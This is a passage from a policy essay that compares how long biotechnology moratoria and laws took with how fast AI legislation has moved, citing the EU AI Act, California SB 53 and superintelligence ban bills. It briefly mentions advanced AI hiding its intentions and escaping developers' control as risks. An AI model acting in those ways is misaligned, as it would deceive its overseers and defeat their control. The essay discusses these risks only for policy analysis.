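Osterholm was right. In February a meeting at the World Health Organization recommended that the halt continue until the authorities had clarified the safety conditions for the work. By October Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka were pressing to restart, in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended*. Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the two teams, so they had an obvious interest, but they raised a real difficulty. Some countries had reviewed their rules and others had not, and they considered it unreasonable to wait for every country to decide. They also argued that the broader ethical questions applied to all research on infectious disease and should not hold up theirs.

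The pause ended on 23 January 2013, when 40 scientists supported resuming work in countries that had dealt with the safety issues, as CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reports. It had lasted about six times as long as planned. Researchers with American funding still had to wait because the US government was finishing its guidelines, according to WGBH's *Scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research* (2013).

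The next halt overran its planned length by much more. In 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the U.S. government stopped new funding for *gain-of-function* research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or better at spreading (U.S. Government, 2014). The pause covered only influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. NIH at first identified just 18 projects that the pause might affect. Agency heads could exempt urgent work, and researchers could still study naturally occurring viruses.

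The pause was to end when the government adopted a new policy. Officials allowed six months for an advisory board and the National Academies to deliberate, then three months to write the policy. The advisory board delivered its recommendations in May 2016, after 19 months. The government took another 19 months to turn them into a policy, and NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) is dated 19 December 2017. Some of the delay in deliberating allowed a much fuller assessment of the risks. The public benefit of the second 19 months, which included a change of president, is less clear. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that the NIH director, Francis Collins, did not consider the new policy a great shift, because NIH had kept funding some of these experiments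 during the pause.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a further halt to federally funded work of this kind and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, but they took about 15 months. Scientists were arguing over the new policy by early August 2026, when SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) appeared. The policy replaced the pause with a ban on federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, including any that could make a pathogen spread more easily. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects halted in 2025 would stay halted. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

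### Halts on genetically modified crops

New Zealand came closest to what advocates of a deliberative pause on AI have in mind. In 2000 the government set up a Royal Commission on Genetic Modification and agreed with industry and researchers that nobody would apply to release a GM organism while the commission sat. The agreement also covered applications to run field trials, with a few exceptions. The commission worked for about 14 months and received more than 10,000 public submissions. In July 2001 it advised the country to keep its options open and proceed with caution.

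The government accepted most of that advice but added a two-year ban on releases so that officials could fill gaps in research and amend the law. Parliament wrote the expiry date, 29 October 2003, into a statute. Large crowds marched to demand an extension, but the government let the ban lapse on that date. Because the halt was in place during the inquiry, the commission did its work before any farmer had planted a GM crop commercially. In all, the halt lasted almost three times as long as the inquiry.

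The legal end of New Zealand's moratorium made little practical difference. Twenty years later, farmers there were still not growing GM crops commercially, because the approval process was demanding and few companies thought it worth applying.

The European Union approved its last GM plant under the old rules in October 1998, though it never formally adopted a moratorium. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block further approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and on tracing GM ingredients. Together they had enough votes to do so. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel later found that a general halt had existed in practice and had caused undue delay.

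The labelling rules took effect in April 2004. In May the European Commission approved imports of a GM sweetcorn for food, a decision left to it because national ministers had failed to agree. So the halt ended after five and a half years, roughly when its stated condition was met, but without the political agreement that the condition was supposed to produce. The gap was longer for growing crops than for importing them, because the EU did not authorise another GM plant for cultivation until 2010. In 2015 it let member states opt out of growing approved crops.

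Swiss voters chose a five-year moratorium on growing GM crops in November 2005, with almost 56% in favour. Switzerland's Gene Technology Act had been in force since 2004, so they could not have been waiting for a basic law on the subject. In 2010 parliament extended the moratorium, partly to await the results of a national research programme. In 2012 the programme reported that it had found no harm to health or the environment from GM plants. Parliament extended the moratorium again, and has now extended it five times. The evidence did not change the outcome because many of the moratorium's supporters cared more about what kind of farming the country should have. Few Swiss farmers were asking for the crops, so politicians also risked little by extending the halt.

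### Proposed lengths for heritable gene editing

After the birth of the first gene-edited babies in 2018, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, Berg among them, proposed a moratorium in the journal *Nature* in March 2019. They suggested that for a fixed period of perhaps five years no country should allow anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited egg, sperm or embryo, though laboratory research could continue. After that period each country would decide for itself, but one that wanted to go ahead would first give public notice and consult others for perhaps two years. It would also have to judge that its society broadly agreed.

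This design separates the fixed pause from the conditions for going ahead, which few of the halts above did. Governments never adopted it as a global agreement, although many already had national bans. Had they adopted it in 2019, the five years would have run out in 2024. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and two other organisations in the field called for a ten-year international moratorium. Different people made the two proposals, so the doubling does not show that anyone extended a pause. Both groups estimated how long the science and the discussion might take, and neither based its number on how long earlier laws had taken.

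### Do pauses become permanent?

Some opponents of an AI pause expect a temporary one to become indefinite. They argue that no existing test can rule out that an advanced AI system is hiding its intentions, so if that is the main fear, a pause that ends only on proof of safety could last for decades. Chips would keep improving in the meantime. Developers who restarted after a long pause could use all the accumulated computing power at once, and legislators who foresaw a sudden jump in capability would have another reason not to let them restart. People with other concerns, such as losing their jobs, would also defend an existing pause. These opponents often cite German nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany suspended its oldest reactors for three months, and none of them returned to regular service before the country gave up nuclear power altogether.

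The biotechnology record supports the weaker claim that pauses usually overrun. The halts in Cambridge, on H5N1 and on gain-of-function research all lasted at least twice as long as planned, and the Swiss one has lasted more than four times as long. There are few cases, and three of them belong to a single American dispute about dangerous viruses. Most of the halts ended, and only the Swiss moratorium and the American halt of 2025 now look as if they might be permanent.

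Two American halts on fetal research were each meant to last until experts had reported, but one ended after 13 months and the other after nearly five years. In July 1974 Congress stopped federally funded research on living fetuses until a national commission had given advice. The commission reported the following May, and the health department lifted the halt in August. In March 1988 the government suspended funding for transplants of tissue from aborted fetuses until a panel had reported. The panel found such research acceptable by the end of that year, but the health secretary extended the suspension indefinitely, and it lasted until President Clinton took office in January 1993. Both groups of experts finished within a year. The second pause continued because the administration objected to abortion, so more expert work would not have ended it.

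An expiry date makes a ban easier to end, but does not guarantee that it will end. New Zealand and Switzerland both wrote one into law. New Zealand's government wanted its ban to end and only had to let it expire. The Swiss parliament had to vote for each extension, and a majority did so every time.

On this evidence, the fear of an indefinite AI pause is reasonable for some pause designs and exaggerated for others. Unlike with Swiss maize, developers, investors and many users would lose a great deal from a halt to AI and would press to end it from the first day, so it is unlikely to linger through indifference. A pause that waits for a consensus on safety and for public support, as the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement proposes, is more likely to become indefinite, because opponents of the technology could withhold the consensus for as long as they liked.

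## The case that inquiry, consultation and legislation run at the same speed

Little of the time Britain took to legislate on embryos was due to the subject itself. Ministers had to find someone to chair an inquiry, its members had to learn some embryology, officials had to read the consultation replies, and the bill had to compete with others for time in Parliament. An inquiry into AI would involve the same kinds of work in the same institutions. Most of that work is reading, arguing and voting, which people don't do much faster when the subject is software. This is the best reason to accept the second premise, that whatever delayed biotechnology laws will also delay AI laws.

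Legal scholarship gives this some support. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) found that railways, IVF, computers and the internet all caused the same four kinds of legal problem. People called for a special law to ban, restrict or encourage the new activity. Lawyers were unsure how existing rules applied to it. Some old rules covered too much or too little, and others had lost their purpose. AI raises all four, but only the first normally needs the kind of statute that N measures, since courts and agencies can deal with much of the rest. Problems of the same kind can also take very different amounts of time to solve.

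The times do vary widely, even within one country. According to the Institute for Government's *Public inquiries*, British inquiries launched since 1990 have taken just over three years on average, but the shortest took 45 days and the longest 13 years and three months. An AI inquiry could fall anywhere in that range. The minimum time for each stage is easier to estimate, because some steps can't be skipped whatever the subject.

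### The least time each stage can take

An inquiry needs a chair and an agreed set of questions before it can begin. Ministers announced an inquiry into a mental health trust in north-east England in December 2025 and had still not appointed a chair the following September. The inquiry into undercover policing took five years to reach its first public hearing. Such inquiries investigate possible wrongdoing, usually under a judge, so a commission on future policy should be easier to set up. Even so, Chwalisz reports for the OECD that about half of the citizens' panels with known preparation times needed at least 12 weeks before their first meeting.

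The inquiry is harder to measure. The UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* puts the recent average for inquiries with legal powers at nearly five years. Much of that time goes on steps a Warnock-style committee would not need, such as waiting for criminal trials or letting people answer criticism before publication. But every member would still have to learn the subject. On Warnock's committee, the developmental biologist Anne McLaren taught the others how an embryo grows.

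Citizens' assemblies give a cleaner measure of learning time, because their members, whom organisers choose by lot, do little except learn, discuss and recommend. Česnulaitytė, in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, gives averages for several formats:

| Format | Typical subjects | Cases | Time in meetings | First to last meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | Constitutions, electoral reform | 6 | 18.8 days | 47 weeks |
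| Citizens' jury or panel | Planning, health, environment | 115 | 4.1 days | 5 weeks |
| Consensus conference | New technology, health, environment | 19 | 4 days | 2 weeks |

So a small group can give a considered opinion on a new technology in two weeks. An assembly takes most of a year partly because organisers use the gaps between meetings to find extra experts and answer members' questions. Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation, sets a minimum of 30 hours of meetings and asks for time between them to reflect. Organisers could hold the 18.8 days of meetings in a single month, but members would lose most of their time to reflect.

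A consultation has to stay open long enough for people to hear about it and reply. British guidance used to recommend 12 weeks, but since 2012 departments have been free to choose a shorter period. In the European Union, national parliaments normally get eight weeks to comment on a proposed law before ministers from the member states can take a position on it.

Drafting can't get far until ministers have decided what they want. The bill then needs parliamentary time. The House of Lords, for example, normally leaves two weekends between a bill's introduction and its first debate, then at least 14 days before detailed scrutiny. Parliaments can waive such rules, but finding more time is harder. A bill on assisted dying for England and Wales ran out of time in 2026. It was due to return five months later, according to *France's National Assembly gives final approval to assisted-dying bill* (Corbet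 and Petrequin, 2026).

EU law needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from member states. Their first attempt to agree, called the first reading, has no deadline. If it fails, each has three months for a second reading, with a possible one-month extension. Laws agreed at first reading in the 2014–2019 parliament took about 18 months on average. The EU's data protection regulation took more than four years, from January 2012 to April 2016, whereas the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, took 22 months. All these times are measured from the European Commission's formal proposal and exclude the preparation before it.

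Once a law passes, applying and enforcing it takes more time. Britain passed its Online Safety Act in October 2023, but platforms' duties on illegal content became enforceable only in March 2025, even though the regulator, Ofcom, already existed. France's new law on assisted dying came into force in August 2026. AP-HP's *Loi n° 2026-794 du 18 août 2026* (2026), from the Paris public hospitals' legal department, explains that doctors cannot apply it until the government has issued decrees, created an oversight commission and built an information system.

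A rough minimum for a broad law on an unfamiliar subject might look like this. The figures are judgements based on these cases:

| Stage | What sets the minimum | Rough minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up an inquiry | Finding a chair and agreeing the questions | 3 months |
| Inquiry | Learning the subject and hearing from people who disagree | 1 year |
| Consultation | Time for people to reply and for officials to respond | 6 months |
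| Policy decisions and drafting | Agreement among ministers | 6 months |
| Parliament | Gaps between debates, and other bills | 6 months |
| Preparing to enforce | Hiring, guidance and detailed rules | 9 months |

The minimum total is just under three years to pass the law and about three and a half to enforce it. Britain's embryo law took almost five years of work before it passed, so a careful government would usually need much longer than the minimum. The minimum also assumes that a majority supports the bill when it is ready, but forming that majority can take any amount of time, and on some questions it may never happen.

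Estimates based on biotechnology dates from the 1980s may now be too short. McKee, Pannell and Norris (2025) show in *Public inquiries* that British inquiries have been getting longer for decades, and partly blame a habit of copying earlier inquiries and an aversion to risk that discourages experiments with quicker methods. Neither cause depends on an inquiry's subject, so both would probably affect an AI inquiry.

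### Where the time goes when citizens deliberate

The citizens' assembly took up a small part of the nearly four years France spent on its assisted dying law. President Macron announced the assembly in September 2022, and it met from that December to April 2023. CESE's *Fin de vie* (2026) reports that members worked for 27 days and heard more than 60 speakers, and that 75.6% of those voting favoured legal assistance in dying. CESE, an official advisory council, ran the assembly and unsurprisingly considers it a success.

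The law took another three years and three months to get through parliament. The government introduced a bill in 2024, but it lapsed when Macron dissolved the National Assembly, according to the campaign group Mehr Demokratie's *France legalises assisted dying following a citizens' assembly*. Xinhua's *L'Assemblée nationale française adopte définitivement une proposition de loi* (2026) reports that the Senate later rejected a new bill three times and that a joint committee of the two chambers failed to find a compromise. The National Assembly overruled the Senate by 291 votes to 241 on 15 July 2026. The Constitutional Council then approved the law with some reservations. The official journal published it on 19 August, according to RTL's *L'aide à mourir entre officiellement dans le droit français* (2026).

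It is hard to argue that the French public needed all of that time. In a January 2026 poll cited by Mehr Demokratie, 87% wanted people at the end of life to be able to choose between palliative care and assisted dying. Such a broad question is little guide to opinion on the details of a law, and legislators did spend many hours on details. But an election and a disagreement between two chambers explain much of the delay. France would face the same obstacles if it legislated on AI, which supports the second premise as a forecast. The 27 days are better evidence of how long people need to think than the four years are.

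Ireland went faster on abortion. Its parliament approved a Citizens' Assembly in July 2016, with 99 randomly chosen members and a chair. Carnegie UK's *Citizens' Assembly of Ireland* (2026) reports that the assembly spent five of its twelve weekends on abortion and the rest on subjects such as climate change and ageing. According to the Council of Europe, the abortion weekends ended in April 2017, a parliamentary committee recommended a referendum that December, and 66.4% of voters supported the change in May 2018. Parliament passed the new abortion law in December 2018, under two and a half years after approving the assembly.

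That is shorter than the minimum in the table, even with a referendum. One reason is that the Irish had been arguing about the constitutional ban since before voters approved it in 1983, so almost everyone already understood the question. The government also published an outline of the abortion law before the referendum, so two stages overlapped. People have had much less time to become familiar with frontier AI, although a government could overlap the stages in the same way.

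The French climate convention led to a law in slightly less time than the Irish assembly did. Macron announced the convention on 25 April 2019 (Climate Change Laws of the World, *Climate Convention report*), and its 150 members voted on their final report in June 2020. The IEA's *Citizen's Climate Convention in France* reports nine months of intensive work and 149 proposals, of which Macron accepted 146. A climate law followed in August 2021, two years and four months after the announcement. Macron had promised to send the proposals on "without filter", but the members were to assess the government's response days before a much-criticised bill reached parliament (Morrow, 2021, *French citizens' climate team judges government in final session*). Even when an assembly finishes on time, others may still have to bargain over what to adopt, which is the slow part.

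### Why laws wait for years and then pass quickly

Political scientists who study how issues reach governments would expect long waits followed by bursts of activity. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon drew on interviews with people working on American health and transport policy to describe three streams that mostly run separately: problems that catch people's attention, proposals that specialists refine for years, and politics, including elections and the public mood. When the three come together, a *policy window* opens and a law becomes possible. The window closes quickly because attention moves on or the people in office change, so somebody who starts writing a proposal only when it opens is often too late.

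In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained the long quiet periods. A legislature can attend to only a few issues at a time, so it leaves most to small circles of officials, experts and companies, who change policy slowly. When an issue draws attention beyond its circle, often because people have come to see it differently, policy can change fast. They called this pattern *punctuated equilibrium*, a term from evolutionary biology. American nuclear power was one of their main examples. Most people saw it as progress in the 1950s, but by the 1970s many saw it as dangerous, and the small group that had promoted it lost control of policy.

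German genetic engineering law fits these theories well, with ten idle years followed by ten months from cabinet approval to a statute. If the theories are right, idle time depends mostly on what else is competing for attention and is a poor measure of how difficult the question is. AI already gets far more political attention than genetic engineering did in Germany around 1980, so its idle time could be much shorter. But the theories explain past delays better than they predict new ones, and neither book offers a way to calculate when a window will open.

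They also suggest that a pause could make legislation less likely. If a halt makes the problem look less urgent, the political opportunity to legislate may pass before parliament acts. A halt that hurts a powerful industry can have the opposite effect, as the Hoechst ruling seems to have had in Germany.

*Regulatory lags for New Technology*, a 2013 set of notes by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, is the best-known attempt to estimate lags for software. It mixes idle time with work in the same way. Its figure of more than six years for self-driving cars runs from 2005, when several vehicles completed a desert race organised by the US Defense Department's research agency, to Nevada's law of 2011. Google's lobbyist first approached Nevada legislators about a bill in January 2011, so the legislative work took less than a year. The law was also permissive, in that it required officials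 to write rules for testing and licensing the cars. It hardly addressed the main dispute, which was who would pay after a crash.

The other two estimates also have weaknesses. The 30-year estimate for hacking starts in the mid-1960s, when people tricked telephone networks into giving them free calls. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986, which makes the gap about 20 years, or 25 if the count ends with the big police operation of 1990. For high-frequency trading, "more than five years" is only a lower limit because Congress had still passed nothing when Branwen wrote.

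Branwen concluded that political responses take about as long as a political cycle, and that AI could advance for five years or more without meaningful political control. The three cases make that warning plausible. But they don't show how much of a five-year lag people would need to deliberate, and all three come mainly from one country.

### Warnock's committee as a model for AI

Verity Harding's *AI Needs You* (2024) makes the fullest argument for copying the Warnock process. Harding, who used to work on policy at Google DeepMind (and is not the Baroness Harding who spoke in the Lords), wants people outside the technology industry to help decide what AI is for. Warnock was a philosopher, and her committee included scientists, doctors and people from other walks of life. They found a rule that most people could live with, the 14-day limit, without being expected to settle when life begins.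 Harding argues that this clear limit reassured the public and gave scientists the confidence to build their careers in the field, so regulation helped British biology to flourish.

This is a persuasive case for the inquiry stage. The Warnock committee took two years, less than the British average for inquiries since 1990, and its report's central rule has lasted four decades. Even then, scientists had to campaign for another five years to win over MPs. A government that appointed an AI commission tomorrow could reasonably hope for a good report in two years, but would be optimistic to expect a law soon afterwards.

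The committee was also lucky that embryo development offered a convenient place to draw a line. The first trace of the future body appears at about 14 days, and anyone can check how many days have passed. AI has no equally convenient line, and the closest equivalent is a limit on the computing power used in training. But developers keep finding ways to get more capable models from the same amount of computing. An AI commission might therefore need longer to find a rule, or have to recommend one that a regulator can revise.

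Harding's case is for a broad, open inquiry, which would not require a halt.

### What happens when a crisis compresses the stages

Legislatures can act within weeks of a disaster, so the minimum in the table is not a firm lower limit. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The UK Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in less than a week in March 2020.

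Some of this speed is misleading because the work had started earlier. British officials already had a draft bill for an influenza pandemic, and much of the Coronavirus Act grew out of it. This fits Kingdon's theory, since the proposal was ready when the policy window opened. The surrogacy law of 1985, passed six months after a scandal, likewise relied on two years of work by Warnock's committee.

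Rules written quickly tend to be worse when nobody has prepared for them. After the flash crash of 2010, American regulators took five weeks to write rules for halting trade in a plunging share. A legal analysis quoted in *Regulatory lags for New Technology* pointed out that the rules covered only certain shares and a few derivatives (contracts whose value depends on a share), so trading in a share could stop while trading in its derivatives carried on. The rules were a pilot scheme, and the gap could be fixed. The Patriot Act's problems lasted longer. The government relied on one section of the act to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised this.

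A crisis mostly shortens the wait for a majority and for parliamentary time. It can't shorten the time needed to learn, so legislators skip the learning or rely on what people had already learned. One AI disaster could produce a statute in two months, which is a serious objection to using N as a forecast. But someone who wants a pause so that the public can deliberate would hardly be satisfied with that statute, and could cite it as a reason to start an inquiry early, while there is still time to do it properly.

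### Can AI speed up deliberation?

Most of the figures so far come from a time when people had to read every submission and write every summary themselves. AI can now do much of this work, which casts doubt on the assumption that deliberation runs at a fixed human speed.

The experiment that made the idea well known is already dated, because it used a language model from 2022. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published it in 2024 as *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Small groups of people in Britain each wrote down their opinions on a public question. The model drafted several statements that the group might agree on, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. Members then criticised the leading statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time,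 and the groups were less divided afterwards.

A 56% preference for the machine is modest, but it can be useful without being much better than a mediator because it can serve thousands of groups at once. The experiment was easier than politics because members did not talk to one another, the system did not check whether their opinions rested on true claims, and no law depended on the outcome.

Later projects have gathered opinions on a larger scale. In early 2025 Bowling Green, Kentucky, used an online platform to ask residents for ideas about the city's future, and used AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit to make sense of the answers. Nearly 8,000 people took part in about a month and cast more than a million votes on one another's ideas. Most of them voted on short statements, which takes far less thought than an assembly member gives to a question over 27 days.

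Governments have made the most practical progress with consultations. In 2025 the UK government tested a tool called Consult on about 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. It reported that the tool and human officials identified nearly the same themes. Later that year Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The same job could easily have taken officials months by hand.

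Warnock's committee received only 695 letters and submissions from the public, which a few people could read in several weeks, so AI would probably have saved it little time. New Zealand's Royal Commission received more than 10,000, so AI might have saved it a good deal of work, but it finished in 14 months without it. Over the whole process of making a law, AI would probably save several months on consultation, perhaps some more on summarising evidence and checking drafts, and little on the other stages. If AI also makes submissions easier to write, officials will receive more of them, and campaigners will find it easier to fake public support.

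AI cannot take over the parts of inquiry, consultation and legislation that people have to do themselves. Commissioners have to understand a question well enough to defend their answer. People need time to hear about a consultation and discuss it with others, and a minister who disagrees with a colleague still has to decide whether to give way. The French senators who voted against assisted dying three times already had plenty of summaries. An AI mediator might help when two chambers disagree over wording, but many politicians oppose a bill because their voters oppose it or because they believe it is wrong.

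So AI tools lower the minimum, perhaps from just under three years to a little over two. It would fall further if legislators began to trust AI advice enough to rely on it without working through the arguments themselves, but the public would then have done less of the deliberating that a pause is meant to protect.

### When slow law is a virtue

Some people think a long wait for legislation is often good. Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislators who respond early to a technology tend to act out of fear and without the knowledge they need. Their rules can lock in early designs and favour large companies that can afford to comply. For example, after Mississippi passed a law requiring social media platforms to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state. Dickinson would rather rely on general laws against fraud and harm, which courts can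 apply to new technologies case by case.

Britain's embryo law is a good example of the benefits of waiting, although Parliament did not wait on purpose.

This view does little to support a pause, since a legal halt on frontier AI would itself be an early and very restrictive law of the kind Dickinson warns against. A weakness of Dickinson's alternative is that courts usually act after somebody has been hurt. That is tolerable when a company can pay for the damage and change its product, but much less so when an AI system could kill large numbers of people or escape its developers' control, because no court could put that right afterwards.

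## How fast AI laws have been made so far

Governments have now made enough AI law to test the second premise directly. If the things that slowed biotechnology laws also slow AI laws, each stage should take about as long for AI as it did for biotechnology. The table shows how long the stages took for six sets of rules. Figures are again in years unless marked otherwise, and the stages don't always add up to the total because of rounding.

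| Rules and question in dispute | Counted from | Idle | Inquiry | Consultation | Bill | Total | Wait to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act (2024): which uses of AI are too risky, and what must developers do before selling a model? | Expert group, June 2018 | 0 | 1¾ | 1¼ | 3¼ | 6 | 8 months to 4 years |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act (2024): what must companies tell users, and which uses need human oversight? | First bill, July 2020 | – | – | – | – | 4½ | 1 year; fines later |
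| California, SB 53 (2025): what must the largest developers disclose about safety? | Earlier bill, SB 1047, February 2024 | 0 | ¾ | 0 | 1 | 1¾ | 3 months |
| New York, RAISE Act (2025): the same | Bill, March 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ¾ | ¾ | 1 year |
| Illinois, SB 315 (2026): must outsiders audit those developers? | California's law, September 2025 | – | – | – | – | ¾ | 5 months; audits from 2028 |
| China, generative AI rules (2023): on what terms may companies offer chatbots to the public? | Draft rules, April 2023 | 0 | 0 | ¼ | None | ¼ | 5 weeks |

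### Six years for a broad law

The EU's AI Act is the nearest equivalent to the embryo laws of 1990, because it is a broad statute on an unfamiliar subject. It took six years, with almost no idle time. Britain put a little under five years of work into its embryo law, and Germany just under six into each of its two laws of 1990. The work therefore took about as long for AI as for biotechnology, but the EU avoided the years of waiting. A single national parliament might be faster, since the EU also had to get its member governments to agree.

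The European Commission appointed 52 experts to advise it on AI in June 2018, and they finished their main recommendations a year later. The Commission published a White Paper in February 2020, received more than 1,200 replies, and proposed an AI law in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council then argued over it for more than three years, about twice the average for EU laws agreed at first reading.

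Part of the reason is that the technology changed while lawmakers were negotiating. The 2021 proposal dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants or assessing credit, and barely covered general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by December 2023 negotiators had agreed on a new chapter for such models. Developers of the most capable ones must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

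The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. The first bans applied from February 2025. The duties on general-purpose models followed that August, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The rules on high-risk uses, which were the core of the original proposal, were due to start on the same day. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products, according to the trade association Leaseurope. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the rules were postponed partly so that the technical standards companies needed would be ready first.

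The AI Act will have taken nine and a half to ten years by the time its high-risk rules apply. That is within the range of the slower biotechnology laws.

The amendment that postponed the EU's rules on high-risk AI took only eight months. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) calls it the first formal set of amendments to the Act. It is debatable whether legislators have reopened the question, since the amendment mostly changes dates. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies that it is not a broad pause on regulation. Britain also amended its embryo law within two years, and nobody concluded that the embryo question was open again. But British clinics were already working under the new law by then, whereas no company has yet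 had to comply with the EU's high-risk rules, so nobody knows whether those rules will last once companies have to follow them.

### California's second attempt

California's case is the most useful for distinguishing laws that pass quickly from laws that are easy to pass, because the same senator, Scott Wiener, tried twice to legislate. He introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to include a means of shutting them down, submit to outside audits and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The legislature passed the bill in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out large models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and appointed a group of academics to study the issue. The group published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* the following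 June.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, left out the duty to hold back dangerous models. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

The bill New York legislators passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law, which has no such bar. Once the law takes effect in January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois went somewhat further in July 2026. Its law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by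 the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Like the biotechnology laws that borrowed from Warnock, these laws are not independent of one another. A state that starts with California's text can skip the inquiry, so New York's nine months are a poor guide to how long it takes to work through the question from the beginning.

South Korea's lag looks more like those for biotechnology. Members of its National Assembly introduced the first AI bill in 2020, and several bills lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. The next Assembly merged 19 new bills into one and passed it that December. The Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI, and puts extra duties on uses that affect health, safety or basic rights. Penalties are small, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

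China was by far the fastest, but seven government agencies issued its 2023 rules as a regulation, without a debate in the legislature. The public had a month to comment. Officials could also build on rules they had recently written for recommendation algorithms and for synthetic images and video. China's three months is evidence of how quickly a prepared government can act when it doesn't need a legislative majority, but it has little bearing on how long a democracy needs to deliberate.

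### What the laws settle

Most of the AI laws that passed quickly require developers to disclose information to the authorities and the public. Few legislators opposed this in principle, which helps explain the speed. Britain's laws on surrogacy agencies and cloning also passed quickly and with little opposition, but each banned a practice. Under SB 53, a company can go on building whatever it likes as long as it describes its precautions.

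Laws on sexual images are a closer match for those narrow bans. The Take It Down Act became law in the United States in May 2025, eleven months after senators introduced it. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them. The EU moved about as quickly. Its amending law also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The Commission had not proposed changing the list of banned practices, according to the compliance guide *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus (Proposal November 2025)* (2026), so legislators must have added the ban in the seven months before they adopted the law.

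The AI Act also lets the Commission restrict a general-purpose model's access to the European market or order its withdrawal, in addition to fining the company. No official has that power over models under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. It goes well beyond requiring disclosure, yet took only about a year to negotiate. But it applies to models that companies put on the market. The Act largely exempts earlier research and development, so it doesn't settle whether anyone may build superintelligence.

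No country has a statute that answers it.

### Congress and the UK Parliament in December 2026

Legislators in the United States and Britain both proposed an answer in September 2026.

On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the American bill, which is separate from the Sanders bill on data centres. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, summarises the bill as a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules in place. People who break the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which shares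 many of the sponsors' worries, told Roll Call (*AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026) that a "more measured approach" was necessary.

The bill's definition of superintelligence is a serious weakness. It includes any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", a far lower standard than outperforming the best experts at virtually everything. One could argue that several models already on sale meet it. The bill also bans "precursor characteristics" such as the ability to deceive people. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that by the sponsors' own account AI in use today has them. The sponsors might reply that this is a reason to act soon. Still, legislators who want to ban only a future technology would have to redraft the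 bill.

The British bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drew up and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September, defines superintelligence by the harm it could do. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would apply to systems that could seriously damage national security because they can displace or get round human authorities. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency, contains another definition. All of these definitions are harder to check than Warnock's 14-day limit.

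More than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Sobel's bill, but the government opposes it, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Like Enoch Powell's embryo bill, Sobel's is a private member's bill, and those rarely become law without the government's help. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers did leave open the possibility of narrower measures on national security.

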